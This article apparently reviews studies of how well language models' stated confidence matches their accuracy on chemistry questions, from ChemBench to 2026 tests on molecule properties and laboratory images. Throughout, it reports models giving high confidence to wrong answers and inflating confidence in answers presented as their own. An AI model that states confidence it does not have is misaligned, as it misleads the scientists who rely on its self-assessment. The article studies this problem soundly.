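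The university concludes that the top models rival undergraduates but have not overtaken trained human expertise. The scores support the claim about undergraduates better than the claim about trained expertise. With 500 questions, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference of 1.8 points is effectively a tie. Second-year students are also an odd choice to represent trained expertise.

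GPT-5 only tied with second-year students, even though it is a stronger model than o1-preview and came out almost a year later. On ChemBench, o1-preview nearly doubled the best score in a group made up largely of doctoral students. The undergraduates in Beijing are unlikely to have known more chemistry than the doctoral students in Jena, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

SUPERChem probably favoured the students, because the questions came from their own university and some may have resembled exams they had prepared for. ChemBench has many questions on facts from databases and regulations, which few chemists memorise. A model trained on a large amount of text has an advantage on such facts, but much less of one on a new six-step problem. Neither result shows how models compare with chemists in general.

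### Did the chemists know when they were wrong?

Körner's article contrasts confident models with self-critical chemists, who "openly admitted in some cases" that they could not answer with certainty. The chemists may have been better calibrated than the models, but Körner gives no confidence figures for them and does not explain how the team observed their doubts.

Expressing doubt is useful only if the doubted answers are the wrong ones. Two chemists could each answer 100 questions, get 33 right and express doubt about 50, but differ in how many of their doubted answers were wrong.

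| | Right when confident | Right when doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist A | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Chemist B | 17 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

An observer would find Chemists A and B equally self-critical, but only Chemist A's doubts are useful for deciding which answers to check. Even so, half of Chemist A's confident answers were wrong, which is a lot of overconfidence if "confident" means about 80% sure.

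The low scores make this a demanding test, because a chemist who hesitated only now and then would still be far too confident. If the best chemist got about a third of the questions right, a well-calibrated chemist with that score would have an average confidence of about 33%, or 1.7 or 2.3 on the models' scale from 1 to 5, depending on the conversion rule.

The contrast between people and models is also not clear-cut. A person can frown, pause or say "I'm not sure" without being asked, while the models' doubts could appear only in the text or in a rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of about 2 on hazard pictograms also indicated doubt, though they weren't helpful.

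Research on human confidence gives some reason for scepticism. Michael and colleagues describe current models as "like people, too sure they are right". *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychologists have found people tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on difficult ones. ChemBench-Mini was difficult for the chemists, so this pattern would make them overconfident. But Xu and colleagues also found that the three models they tested adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of a task less than people do. That fits Jablonka's impression that the chemists became more hesitant on hard questions about structures while the models did not.

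Studies in other fields have also tested models and asked experts to rate their confidence. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, experts and models chose between two versions of a research abstract, and both were right more often when they were more confident. The paper calls both "calibrated", but this pattern shows discrimination, meaning that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and both could still be overconfident. The researchers also measured the two kinds of confidence differently. They used the experts' own ratings, but calculated each model's confidence from how much more probable one abstract was than the other under that model.

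The experts who predicted the outcomes of recent experiments were overconfident, although they were good at telling their correct predictions from their incorrect ones. If the ChemBench volunteers were like them, they would have been better at this than most of the models, but still overconfident overall. This is a guess based on other fields, but there is more evidence for it than for the idea that the volunteers were well calibrated.

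ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, show what a direct comparison looks like. They asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and to state a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. A volunteer answered the same questions in the same format. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

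The volunteer judged confidence about as well as the best models and much better than the worst. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, against 0.103 for the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

A single answer could account for the gap of 0.002 between the volunteer and the best models. An answer given at 70% confidence adds 0.09 to the total if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, so changing one such answer from right to wrong would change the average over 200 questions by 0.002. The shared format also did not equalize conditions, since the volunteer had internet access and exactly one minute per question. And one volunteer cannot represent chemists or people in general.

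ChemBench could easily have collected the same kind of evidence from chemists. The website already showed the questions and recorded the answers, so the team could have added a rating from 1 to 5 with the same wording that the models received. Even one chemist's ratings could have been enough to distinguish useful confidence ratings from random ones. If that chemist answered a third of 236 questions correctly and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, the margin of error would be about 0.07. Ratings from all 19 chemists would also have shown whether chemists differ from one another as much as models do.

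## Why would a model be confident in a wrong chemistry answer?

The best-supported explanation is that a model's confidence falls much less than its accuracy when questions get harder. Models may also favour answers presented as their own, and the confidence they state depends on how someone asks for it. These are only possible explanations for wrong answers on ChemBench, because none of the studies behind them used its questions.

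On ChemBench, models gave confident wrong answers on topics where they did badly, and some models' confidence ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones. An explanation has to account for both results, but they may have different causes, because an overconfident model can still rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call people's overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It follows from simple arithmetic if confidence responds only weakly to difficulty. Suppose that average confidence on a topic depends on accuracy along a straight line:

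$$\text{confidence} = a + b \times \text{accuracy}$$

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

$$\text{overconfidence} = a - (1-b) \times \text{accuracy}$$

Here b is how many points confidence falls for each one-point fall in accuracy. Overconfidence is the same on every topic if b is 1, but grows as accuracy falls if b is less than 1.

Xu and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice chemistry questions at high school, college and expert level, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The last column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident in every confidence bin.

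| Chemistry level | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 79.0% | 12.5 points | 91.5% |
| College | 59.0% | 31.1 points | 90.1% |
| Expert | 35.0% | 48.5 points | 83.5% |

Accuracy fell by 44 points from the easiest level to the hardest, while confidence fell by only 8, so b is about 0.18. The other two models were similar: accuracy fell by 27 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 for Llama 3 70B, while implied confidence fell by about 6 for each.

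As an illustration, the line through GPT-4o's easiest and hardest levels can be applied to two chemistry topics. On an easy topic with 90% accuracy, confidence would be about 93%, so overconfidence would be 3 or 4 points. On a topic with 22% accuracy, which is what o1-preview scored on counting NMR signals, confidence would still be 81%, so overconfidence would be 59 points. These figures are not estimates of o1-preview's confidence, because the line comes from a different model and different questions.

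### A test with known difficulty

Michael and colleagues looked for the same effect in 11 models across six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between sets. On science trivia, GPT-4o was slightly underconfident, with 97% accuracy and an average confidence of 92%. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, its accuracy was 36% and its average confidence was 86%.

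Those two sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the team built a test in which only difficulty changes. They tell the model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model then estimates the probability that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers can calculate the real probability from official life tables, so they don't need to judge how hard a question is or infer it from the models' mistakes.

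| Guess must be within | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. From the hardest to the easiest, their confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, so b, the ratio of the two, was about 0.56. GPT-4o's confidence in chemistry rose much less with the true probability.

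One likely reason is that it is easy to see how hard a lifespan question is, since guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20. A SMILES string, such as the one for meta-xylene, doesn't show how hard the question is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, found something similar. The models could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. A red herring also did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy.

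A model can be highly confident even when it does no better than guessing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, three of six models matched texts to their authors at close to or below the rate expected by chance, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%.

On the lifespan test, models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, barely changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty.

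Part of the reasoning models' lead may come from memory of the life tables, which are public. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their responses. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only one response and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memory does not explain the whole lead. The lead also did not extend to every task. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right 42% of the time with an average confidence of 81%.

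### How well the effect fits ChemBench

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave confidence ratings on ChemBench, are both chat models, so the chat results are the relevant ones. GPT-4 gave high ratings on seven safety questions but got six of them wrong, which fits the effect well. Jablonka's impression that confident errors stood out on questions about structures, one of the hardest parts of the benchmark, also fits well.

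A weak response to topic difficulty cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low confidence ratings for hazard pictograms were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The model would also have to be poor at telling harder pictogram questions from easier ones.

The hard-easy effect is also more of a pattern than a mechanism. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, and anything that makes the signal noisier will produce the effect. A model would show it if it failed to detect difficulty, or if it detected difficulty but habitually gave the same confidence score.

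### Models favour answers presented as their own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's, and then asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

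They did this with six downloadable models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, and measured confidence in three ways. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn every time:

- by 16 points when they read the probability of the word "true" after asking whether the answer was correct,
- by 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and
- by 27 points when it chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

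GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Of the three methods, the phrases are the closest to ChemBench's ratings from 1 to 5, and they produced the largest effect.

The experiment measures what happens when an answer is labelled as the model's own, which may differ from what happens when the model has worked it out. The researchers put all four options for each question in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have chosen at least three of them. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" in one version to "the answer" in the other. Both make the size of the effect uncertain.

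Only one of a question's four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. When each option was tested as the model's own answer, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315%. Presenting the options as the user's answers reduced the totals to between 135% and 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a larger cause in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. When the researchers measured confidence using the models' internal probabilities for the options, the average ECE was 0.06 before this tuning and 0.19 after it. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. Michael and colleagues suggest this may happen because training on people's preferences rewards models for expressing more confidence, if people prefer answers that sound sure. All the chat models on ChemBench had gone through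 such tuning, so it could have raised their confidence on every topic.

A model can only be biased towards an answer it already has. ChemBench asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, so this bias probably explains little of the benchmark's own result. It applies more directly when a student gets an answer from a chatbot and then asks how sure it is.

Xu and colleagues' results on chemistry questions support the idea that answering raises confidence. They also gave the models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. The table compares this request with two that also asked for answers.

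| ECE on expert chemistry | Confidence with each answer | Answer ten, then estimate the number right | Estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.5 points | 30.6 points | 16.1 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8 points | 52.8 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.7 points | 47.2 points | 22.2 points |

For Claude and Llama, nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out the answers. For GPT-4o, a little over half came from asking for one estimate per ten questions. But a chemist can't tell from an estimate of "four out of ten" which four they are. Claude's and Llama's estimates also changed fairly little with their accuracy, so the new request mostly lowered their usual confidence. That helps on hard questions but can make them underconfident on easy ones.

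### The form of the request

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) showed that a confidence measurement can depend heavily on details that researchers often leave out of their papers. They tested five small downloadable models on four sets of questions. In their main experiment, they kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 15% after the question alone and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

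That choice could change whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence was better calibrated in one context and worse in the other. Token probabilities would therefore probably not have given ChemBench's team a single measure of confidence either.

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on stated confidence, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, changing from one correct form to another moved the average confidence by 11 points. If the same is true of chemistry answers, a model might give "methanol" and "methyl alcohol" different confidences. This matters less for ChemBench's multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter.

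The models also had trouble telling right answers from believable wrong ones. They gave a correct answer only 6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got higher confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer came out ahead 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were better at rejecting answers that did not fit the question. When the researchers had no believable wrong answer and used the answer to a different question instead, confidence dropped to 18%.

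This may be the closest match to ChemBench's flat lines. A wrong set of hazard pictograms usually looks like a right one, and "four signals" looks as plausible as "three" for a small aromatic molecule. If a model's confidence mainly reflects whether an answer looks like the right kind of answer, a competent model will be confident in nearly all of its mistakes. However, the models in this experiment had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge better.

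On questions they had got wrong, the models were about 4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's, even though the answers had no labels showing which model wrote them. The preference may therefore come from agreement with the answer. It was much weaker than the effect of labels that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

A model may also give a wrong answer high confidence because it habitually reports the same few numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. When the researchers changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, every model's numbers clustered even more tightly near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's responses covered 12.4% of the original scale but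 only 7.2% of the new one. If GPT-5.2 had converted its numbers to the new scale, that share would have stayed the same. A model that habitually answered 4 or 5 on ChemBench's scale would produce both confident errors and a nearly flat line.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models gave more stable confidence when researchers reworded the request. The wording may therefore have mattered less for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Kim and Kang's small models. But stable confidence isn't necessarily accurate, since a model that always states 95% is also stable.

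### Readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may also reflect how committed it is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they gave their ratings.

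The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all models and tests. For the four models that did not reason first, including GPT-4o, Kumaran also removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a typical AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

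The same separation appeared inside one of the models, Gemma 4. A simple classifier could predict the later choice from the model's internal activity just after it answered, with an AUROC of 0.94, but a classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also places the source of stated confidence after the answer. Intervening on the activity that produces the first word of an answer did not change the confidence the model later stated, so the model does not simply report its token probabilities as its confidence.

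On this account, a confidence rating of 5 on ChemBench means roughly "I would give this answer", so a chemist who reads it as "this is probably right" misunderstands it. That would help explain ratings that have little relation to correctness. It doesn't explain why a model is ready to give one wrong answer and not another. The evidence also comes from ratings of finished answers, while the ChemBench ratings concern the ability to answer.

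### A test that would separate the explanations

These causes can operate together, so a useful experiment would vary them separately on the same chemistry answers. A model would answer every ChemBench question once, and the researchers would save and grade the answers. In fresh conversations, they would ask for its confidence in three ways: with the question alone, with the saved answer presented as the model's, and with the same answer presented as the user's. In both of the last two requests, they would refer to it as "the answer". They would make each request on a scale from 1 to 5 and on a scale from 0 to 20. Finally, the model would choose to keep or withdraw each answer.

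The marks would be the same in every version, so any change in overconfidence would have to come from the stated confidence. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Weak response to difficulty | Overconfidence grows with difficulty in all six versions, and by similar amounts in safety and NMR |
| Favouring its own answers | Confidence falls when the same answer appears as the user's |
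| Form of the request | The gap between confidence and accuracy, or the AUROC, changes with the scale |
| Readiness to stand by an answer | Ratings predict which answers the model keeps better than which are right |

The researchers would need to measure difficulty without using the tested model's own mistakes, for example by using the share of other models that got each question wrong. Otherwise, questions that the model missed by bad luck would count as hard, and some of the hard-easy effect would appear by chance.

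The experiment would take fairly little compute, since six ratings for each of 2,788 questions come to 16,728 short responses. The 236 questions in ChemBench-Mini would be enough to detect a preference for the model's own answers. If the change in rating from switching the label has a standard deviation of one step, the average change over those questions has a margin of error of about 0.13 steps. GPT-5.2's 11-point preference would be about half a step, well above that margin. Comparing topics would take the full set, because ChemBench-Mini has only about 26 questions per topic, which raises the margin to nearly 0.4 steps.

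## Do newer models know when they are wrong about chemistry?

They do to a limited extent. In tests from 2026, most newer models gave somewhat higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, or stated more uncertainty where their errors were larger. The link between confidence and accuracy was weak in the tests closest to chemistry, and none of these tests used ChemBench's questions. There is much stronger evidence that newer models have become more accurate.

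### Reading molecules

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions about organic molecules that Nicholas Runcie and two colleagues at Oxford generated with software. Models have to write a short answer, whereas nine in ten ChemBench questions are multiple-choice. Three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) got 50% to 57% right at their highest settings, while three models that answered without reasoning got 3% to 7%. Two of the models that answered without reasoning were versions from 2025, so age does not explain the gap. More reasoning also raised the scores on every type of task.

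Runcie later ran the test on GPT-5, which scored 70.2% without tools, as reported in *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*. GPT-5 was almost perfect in four of the eight categories: counting carbons, counting rings, finding the shortest path between two atoms, and working out from seven related molecules how much each side group adds to a measured value. It made one mistake in 108 shortest-path questions. o3-mini had struggled a lot with shuffled SMILES strings on that task, so GPT-5 seems to have largely overcome the problem there.

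This doesn't show how well GPT-5 would count NMR signals, the ChemBench task on which o1-preview scored 22%. Counting them requires recognising a molecule's symmetry. In the closest ChemIQ task, the model is given two different strings for the same molecule and has to work out which atoms correspond. That task is not one of the four that GPT-5 had nearly mastered.

ChemIQ also includes the reverse NMR task, working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. The reasoning models were right 73% to 94% of the time on simulated one-dimensional spectra of molecules with up to ten non-hydrogen atoms. Larger molecules with two-dimensional spectra were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of 50, while GPT-5 and o3-mini each solved 3.

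The models in ChemIQ did not state their confidence, but the Oxford team tested how consistently o3-mini answered by running it five times at its highest setting. It got 33% of the questions right every time and 29% wrong every time, and its results varied on the other 38%. A model with accurate confidence estimates would give middling confidence on many of the questions in that last group, because whether its answer is right depends partly on chance.

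### Choosing compounds

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench in November 2026. The benchmark tests decisions in early drug research, using 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%.

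The best model scored 84.5% overall, but its results differed sharply between parts of the test. It earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecular structures, 50.4% for ranking and selecting compounds, and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties. If the overall score pools the credit from every part, the two weak parts must carry less than a third of the available credit, because a larger share would keep the total below 84.5% even with full marks on everything else.

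凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of the structure problems, in which the model had to join a given core and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of only 15 atoms, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna produced two unconnected pieces.

The weak result on selecting compounds resembles the results on ChemBench's preference questions, where 2024 models often did no better than chance. But MedChemBench's problems require more than choosing between two molecules, so earning half the credit is not equivalent to guessing. The models also worked without tools and had one attempt per response. OpenAI could not rule out that the models had seen the published sources in training, which would make the scores too high.

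These scores measure only accuracy, but they show why confidence still matters for a model that earns 84.5% overall. A chemist who had seen it rebuild many structures would have good reason to trust the next structure, but much less reason to trust its choice of compound. If the model sounded equally sure of both, it would be badly overconfident about the choice.

### Newer scores on ChemBench itself

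Running the newest models on ChemBench would be the most direct update. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model that also reads images, includes ChemBench among its tests. It reports 2,788 questions and cites Mirza and colleagues, so this is the Jena benchmark, not the Shanghai one with the same name.

A new score is not necessarily comparable with the scores from 2024, even if the questions are the same. The two earlier ChemBench leaderboards disagree, perhaps because the questions or the scoring software changed. A fair comparison would run an old and a new model with the same version of the questions and the same scoring software. It would also have to account for the possibility that the newer model was trained on the questions, which are public.

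### Predictions with a margin of error

In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven models available in October 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are among the models that scored more than 80% on MedChemBench.

Each prompt listed between 30 and 1,000 molecules as SMILES strings, with a measured value for each, and then gave one more string. The model had to predict that molecule's value and state its uncertainty. The prompt defined the uncertainty so that the measured value should fall within the prediction plus or minus that amount about 68% of the time. A prediction of 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.5 therefore means about a 68% chance that the measured value lies between 1.9 and 2.9. ChemBench's ratings from 1 to 5 had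 no such definition.

The models made three predictions for each of 150 test molecules in four datasets, and the team averaged the three.

| Dataset | Value to predict | Test molecules found in open training text | Models that seemed to recall values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | How a compound divides between octanol and water | 0% | 0 of 7 |
| BACE | How strongly a compound inhibits the enzyme BACE-1 | 0% | 0 of 7 |
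| Antiviral | How strongly a compound inhibits an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19 | 0% | 0 of 7 |
| ESOL | How well a compound dissolves in water | 32.4% | 6 of 7 |

The last two columns give the results of two checks for contamination, which means that the answers were already in a model's training data. If a model remembers a published value, its uncertainty is poor evidence of how well it judges its own predictions. The team searched seven open collections of training text for the test molecules and, for the first three datasets, used only molecules that appeared in none of the collections. They also removed near-duplicates of the test molecules, such as mirror images, from the examples in the prompts.

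In the second check, the team asked each model to give the published value to three significant figures, without any examples. They looked for models that matched more digits than expected by chance, given the distribution of values. On ESOL, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37.2% of the values exactly.

Neither check can prove that a dataset is clean. Companies do not publish their training data, and two of the three "clean" datasets come from ChEMBL, a public database that the models may have been trained on in another form. Still, the difference between ESOL and the other three is large, so the team could use ESOL as a memorised dataset for comparison.

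### Accuracy against conventional methods

Busch and colleagues also trained eight conventional methods on the same molecules that the language models were given. The strongest included TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data, and a Gaussian process, which predicts a molecule's value from those of similar molecules.

With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method on all four datasets. On lipophilicity, its typical error was 0.60, against 1.17 for TabPFN. The scale is logarithmic, so these errors mean being wrong by factors of about 4 and 15. The lead shrank with more examples, because the conventional methods had more to learn from.

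Asking for more reasoning made little difference. On the three clean datasets, typical errors changed by between −0.12 and +0.06 from the low setting to the high one, with no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced no separate reasoning at any setting. More reasoning does help on questions that a model can work out step by step, as ChemIQ showed. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), some models also did worse on chemistry questions that involved calculation than on those that didn't, and the gap seemed to close with more reasoning. But a laboratory measurement can't be worked out from a SMILES string, so a model has to estimate the value from what it knows about similar compounds.

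### How well uncertainty ranked the errors

A useful uncertainty should be large where the error is large. To measure this, Busch and colleagues ranked the 150 molecules by stated uncertainty and by the size of the error, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of molecules and d is the difference between a molecule's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An invented example with five molecules shows what a value of 0.4 looks like.

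| Molecule | Stated uncertainty | Actual error | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by error | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The order is mostly sensible, and confidence was lowest for molecule E, which had the largest error. But the prediction with the highest confidence, for molecule A, had the second-largest error.

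On the clean datasets, most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest was 0.46. With 150 molecules, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, so small differences between models could be due to chance. More examples did not consistently improve or worsen the ranking.

These weak correlations don't necessarily mean that the models judged themselves badly. The conventional methods did about equally well with their own uncertainties. Luck also limits the correlation any method could achieve, because even a very uncertain prediction is sometimes close to the truth. Suppose a forecaster knew the exact uncertainty of each prediction, errors followed a bell curve, and about two thirds of the uncertainties were within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The forecaster's rank correlation would still be only about 0.45. Nobody knows how much the true uncertainty varies in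 these datasets, so the best models could be close to the limit or well below it.

The models seem to have based their stated uncertainty on familiarity. With 30 examples, they stated less uncertainty the more closely a test molecule resembled one of the examples (typical rank correlation −0.56). Their actual errors depended much less on resemblance (typical correlation −0.21). Unfamiliarity was therefore a poor guide to where predictions went wrong on these datasets, although it is reasonable to be less sure about an unfamiliar molecule.

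Repeating the question worked no better than asking the model for its uncertainty. The team compared each model's stated uncertainty with the spread of its three predictions. On the clean datasets, the spread ranked the errors better in only 8 of 126 comparisons. Three repeats measure spread only roughly, and more might have done better but would have cost more to run.

### Using only the surest predictions

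A chemist who can't measure every compound might keep the half of the predictions with the lowest stated uncertainty and ignore the rest. Busch and colleagues measured how much this would help by comparing the typical error of the kept half with that of all the predictions:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the surest half}}{\text{error of all predictions}}$$

A gain of 0.25 means the kept predictions have 25% smaller errors. On the antiviral dataset, the median gain of the language models was between 0.16 and 0.32 once they had at least 60 examples, while TabPFN's was between 0.33 and 0.51. On lipophilicity, the language models were at least as good as TabPFN with up to 120 examples. Uncertainties with similar rank correlations can therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are.

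The accuracy of the kept half also depends on the model's overall accuracy. The best language model's kept half was clearly the most accurate only on lipophilicity, and only with small numbers of examples. On BACE and the antiviral data, it was about as accurate as that of the best conventional method, which costs far less to run.

### Ranking is different from calibration

Busch and colleagues chose not to assess calibration. Like the AUROC, rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so doubling every uncertainty in the invented example would leave ρ at 0.4. A calibration test would check whether the measured values fell within the stated margins about 68% of the time.

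The study therefore can't show whether these models are overconfident about molecules. Its results are most relevant to whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which some models' confidence ratings in ChemBench failed to do. They suggest that current models have at least some of this ability. The comparison is loose, however, because predicting a number from examples is quite different from choosing the right hazard pictograms, and GPT-4 was not in both tests.

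The paper gives some figures on the size of the uncertainties for ESOL, the dataset that most of the models had partly memorised. The table below shows the root mean square, a kind of average, of the errors after dividing each by its stated uncertainty. A value of 1 means that the uncertainties were about the right size, a lower value means that they were too large, and a higher value means that they were too small. "Recalled" molecules are those whose published value at least one of the seven models had reproduced.

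| | All molecules | Recalled | Never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| TabPFN | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks slightly underconfident overall, but its uncertainties were more than twice as large as they should have been on recalled molecules and about a fifth too small on the others. Part of this difference must arise because the recalled molecules are easier to predict in general, since TabPFN had no access to published values and shows a similar but smaller difference.

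Memorisation also made the models look better at judging their own accuracy. Their rank correlations on ESOL were about 0.4 to 0.6, higher than on the clean datasets, probably because a model can partly distinguish memorised values from those it has to estimate. The same problem could affect a repeat of the ChemBench confidence test with new models. If their ratings track correctness better, the models may have become better at judging their chemistry answers, or they may be recognising questions from their training data. New, unpublished questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

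### Ratings from 1 to 5 on laboratory images

*VIALS* asked for confidence in a way closer to ChemBench's. Its prompt defined each rating from 1 to 5, and a 4 meant "likely correct; only limited uncertainty remains".

That definition mostly avoids the problem of converting ratings into probabilities. A 4 means the answer is likely correct, so answers rated 4 or 5 should be right more than half the time, whatever exact probability a 4 represents. Even the best model was right on only 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5, so every model in the comparison was overconfident by at least 20 percentage points on those answers.

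The ratings still carried some information, since seven of the nine models were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on their highly rated answers. For example, a hypothetical model at the top of that range might rate 50 of 100 answers highly and get 15 of those right, but only 5 of the other 50. If its ratings are treated as simply high or low, its AUROC is 0.66, which is clearly better than chance. But a scientist who acted only on its highly rated answers would be wrong 70% of the time.

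The other two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, gave high ratings to more than 96% of their answers, leaving too few low ratings for a reliable comparison. Gemini 3.7 Flash tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for the highest accuracy in the main test, at 26.5%, so even one of the most accurate models gave nearly all its answers high ratings.

VIALS was a hard test of perception, with 161 questions about images such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps. Only about 20 of the questions show molecular structures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on those, with 31.7%. In one example, Grok 4.6 correctly identified the ketones and the double bond in a steroid but answered that it had no alcohol groups, when it had two. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the image. A model that misreads an image may reason correctly from the misreading and have no reason to lower its confidence, which is less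 likely to happen with ChemBench's text.

Software tools that let the models crop, enlarge and measure the images raised Claude Opus 5's score from 24.4% to as much as 65.8%. The confidence test covered only models without tools. If their confidence ratings stayed the same with tools, much of the overconfidence would disappear because more answers would be right. But tools might also raise the models' confidence ratings.

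### The most accurate model and the best judge

The 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested gave their confidence as percentages, so their calibration can be checked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its answers right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0% right but had the best Brier score. Its lead over Gemini disappeared when the scores were rounded and was smaller than the variation between runs, so the two models were tied on this measure.

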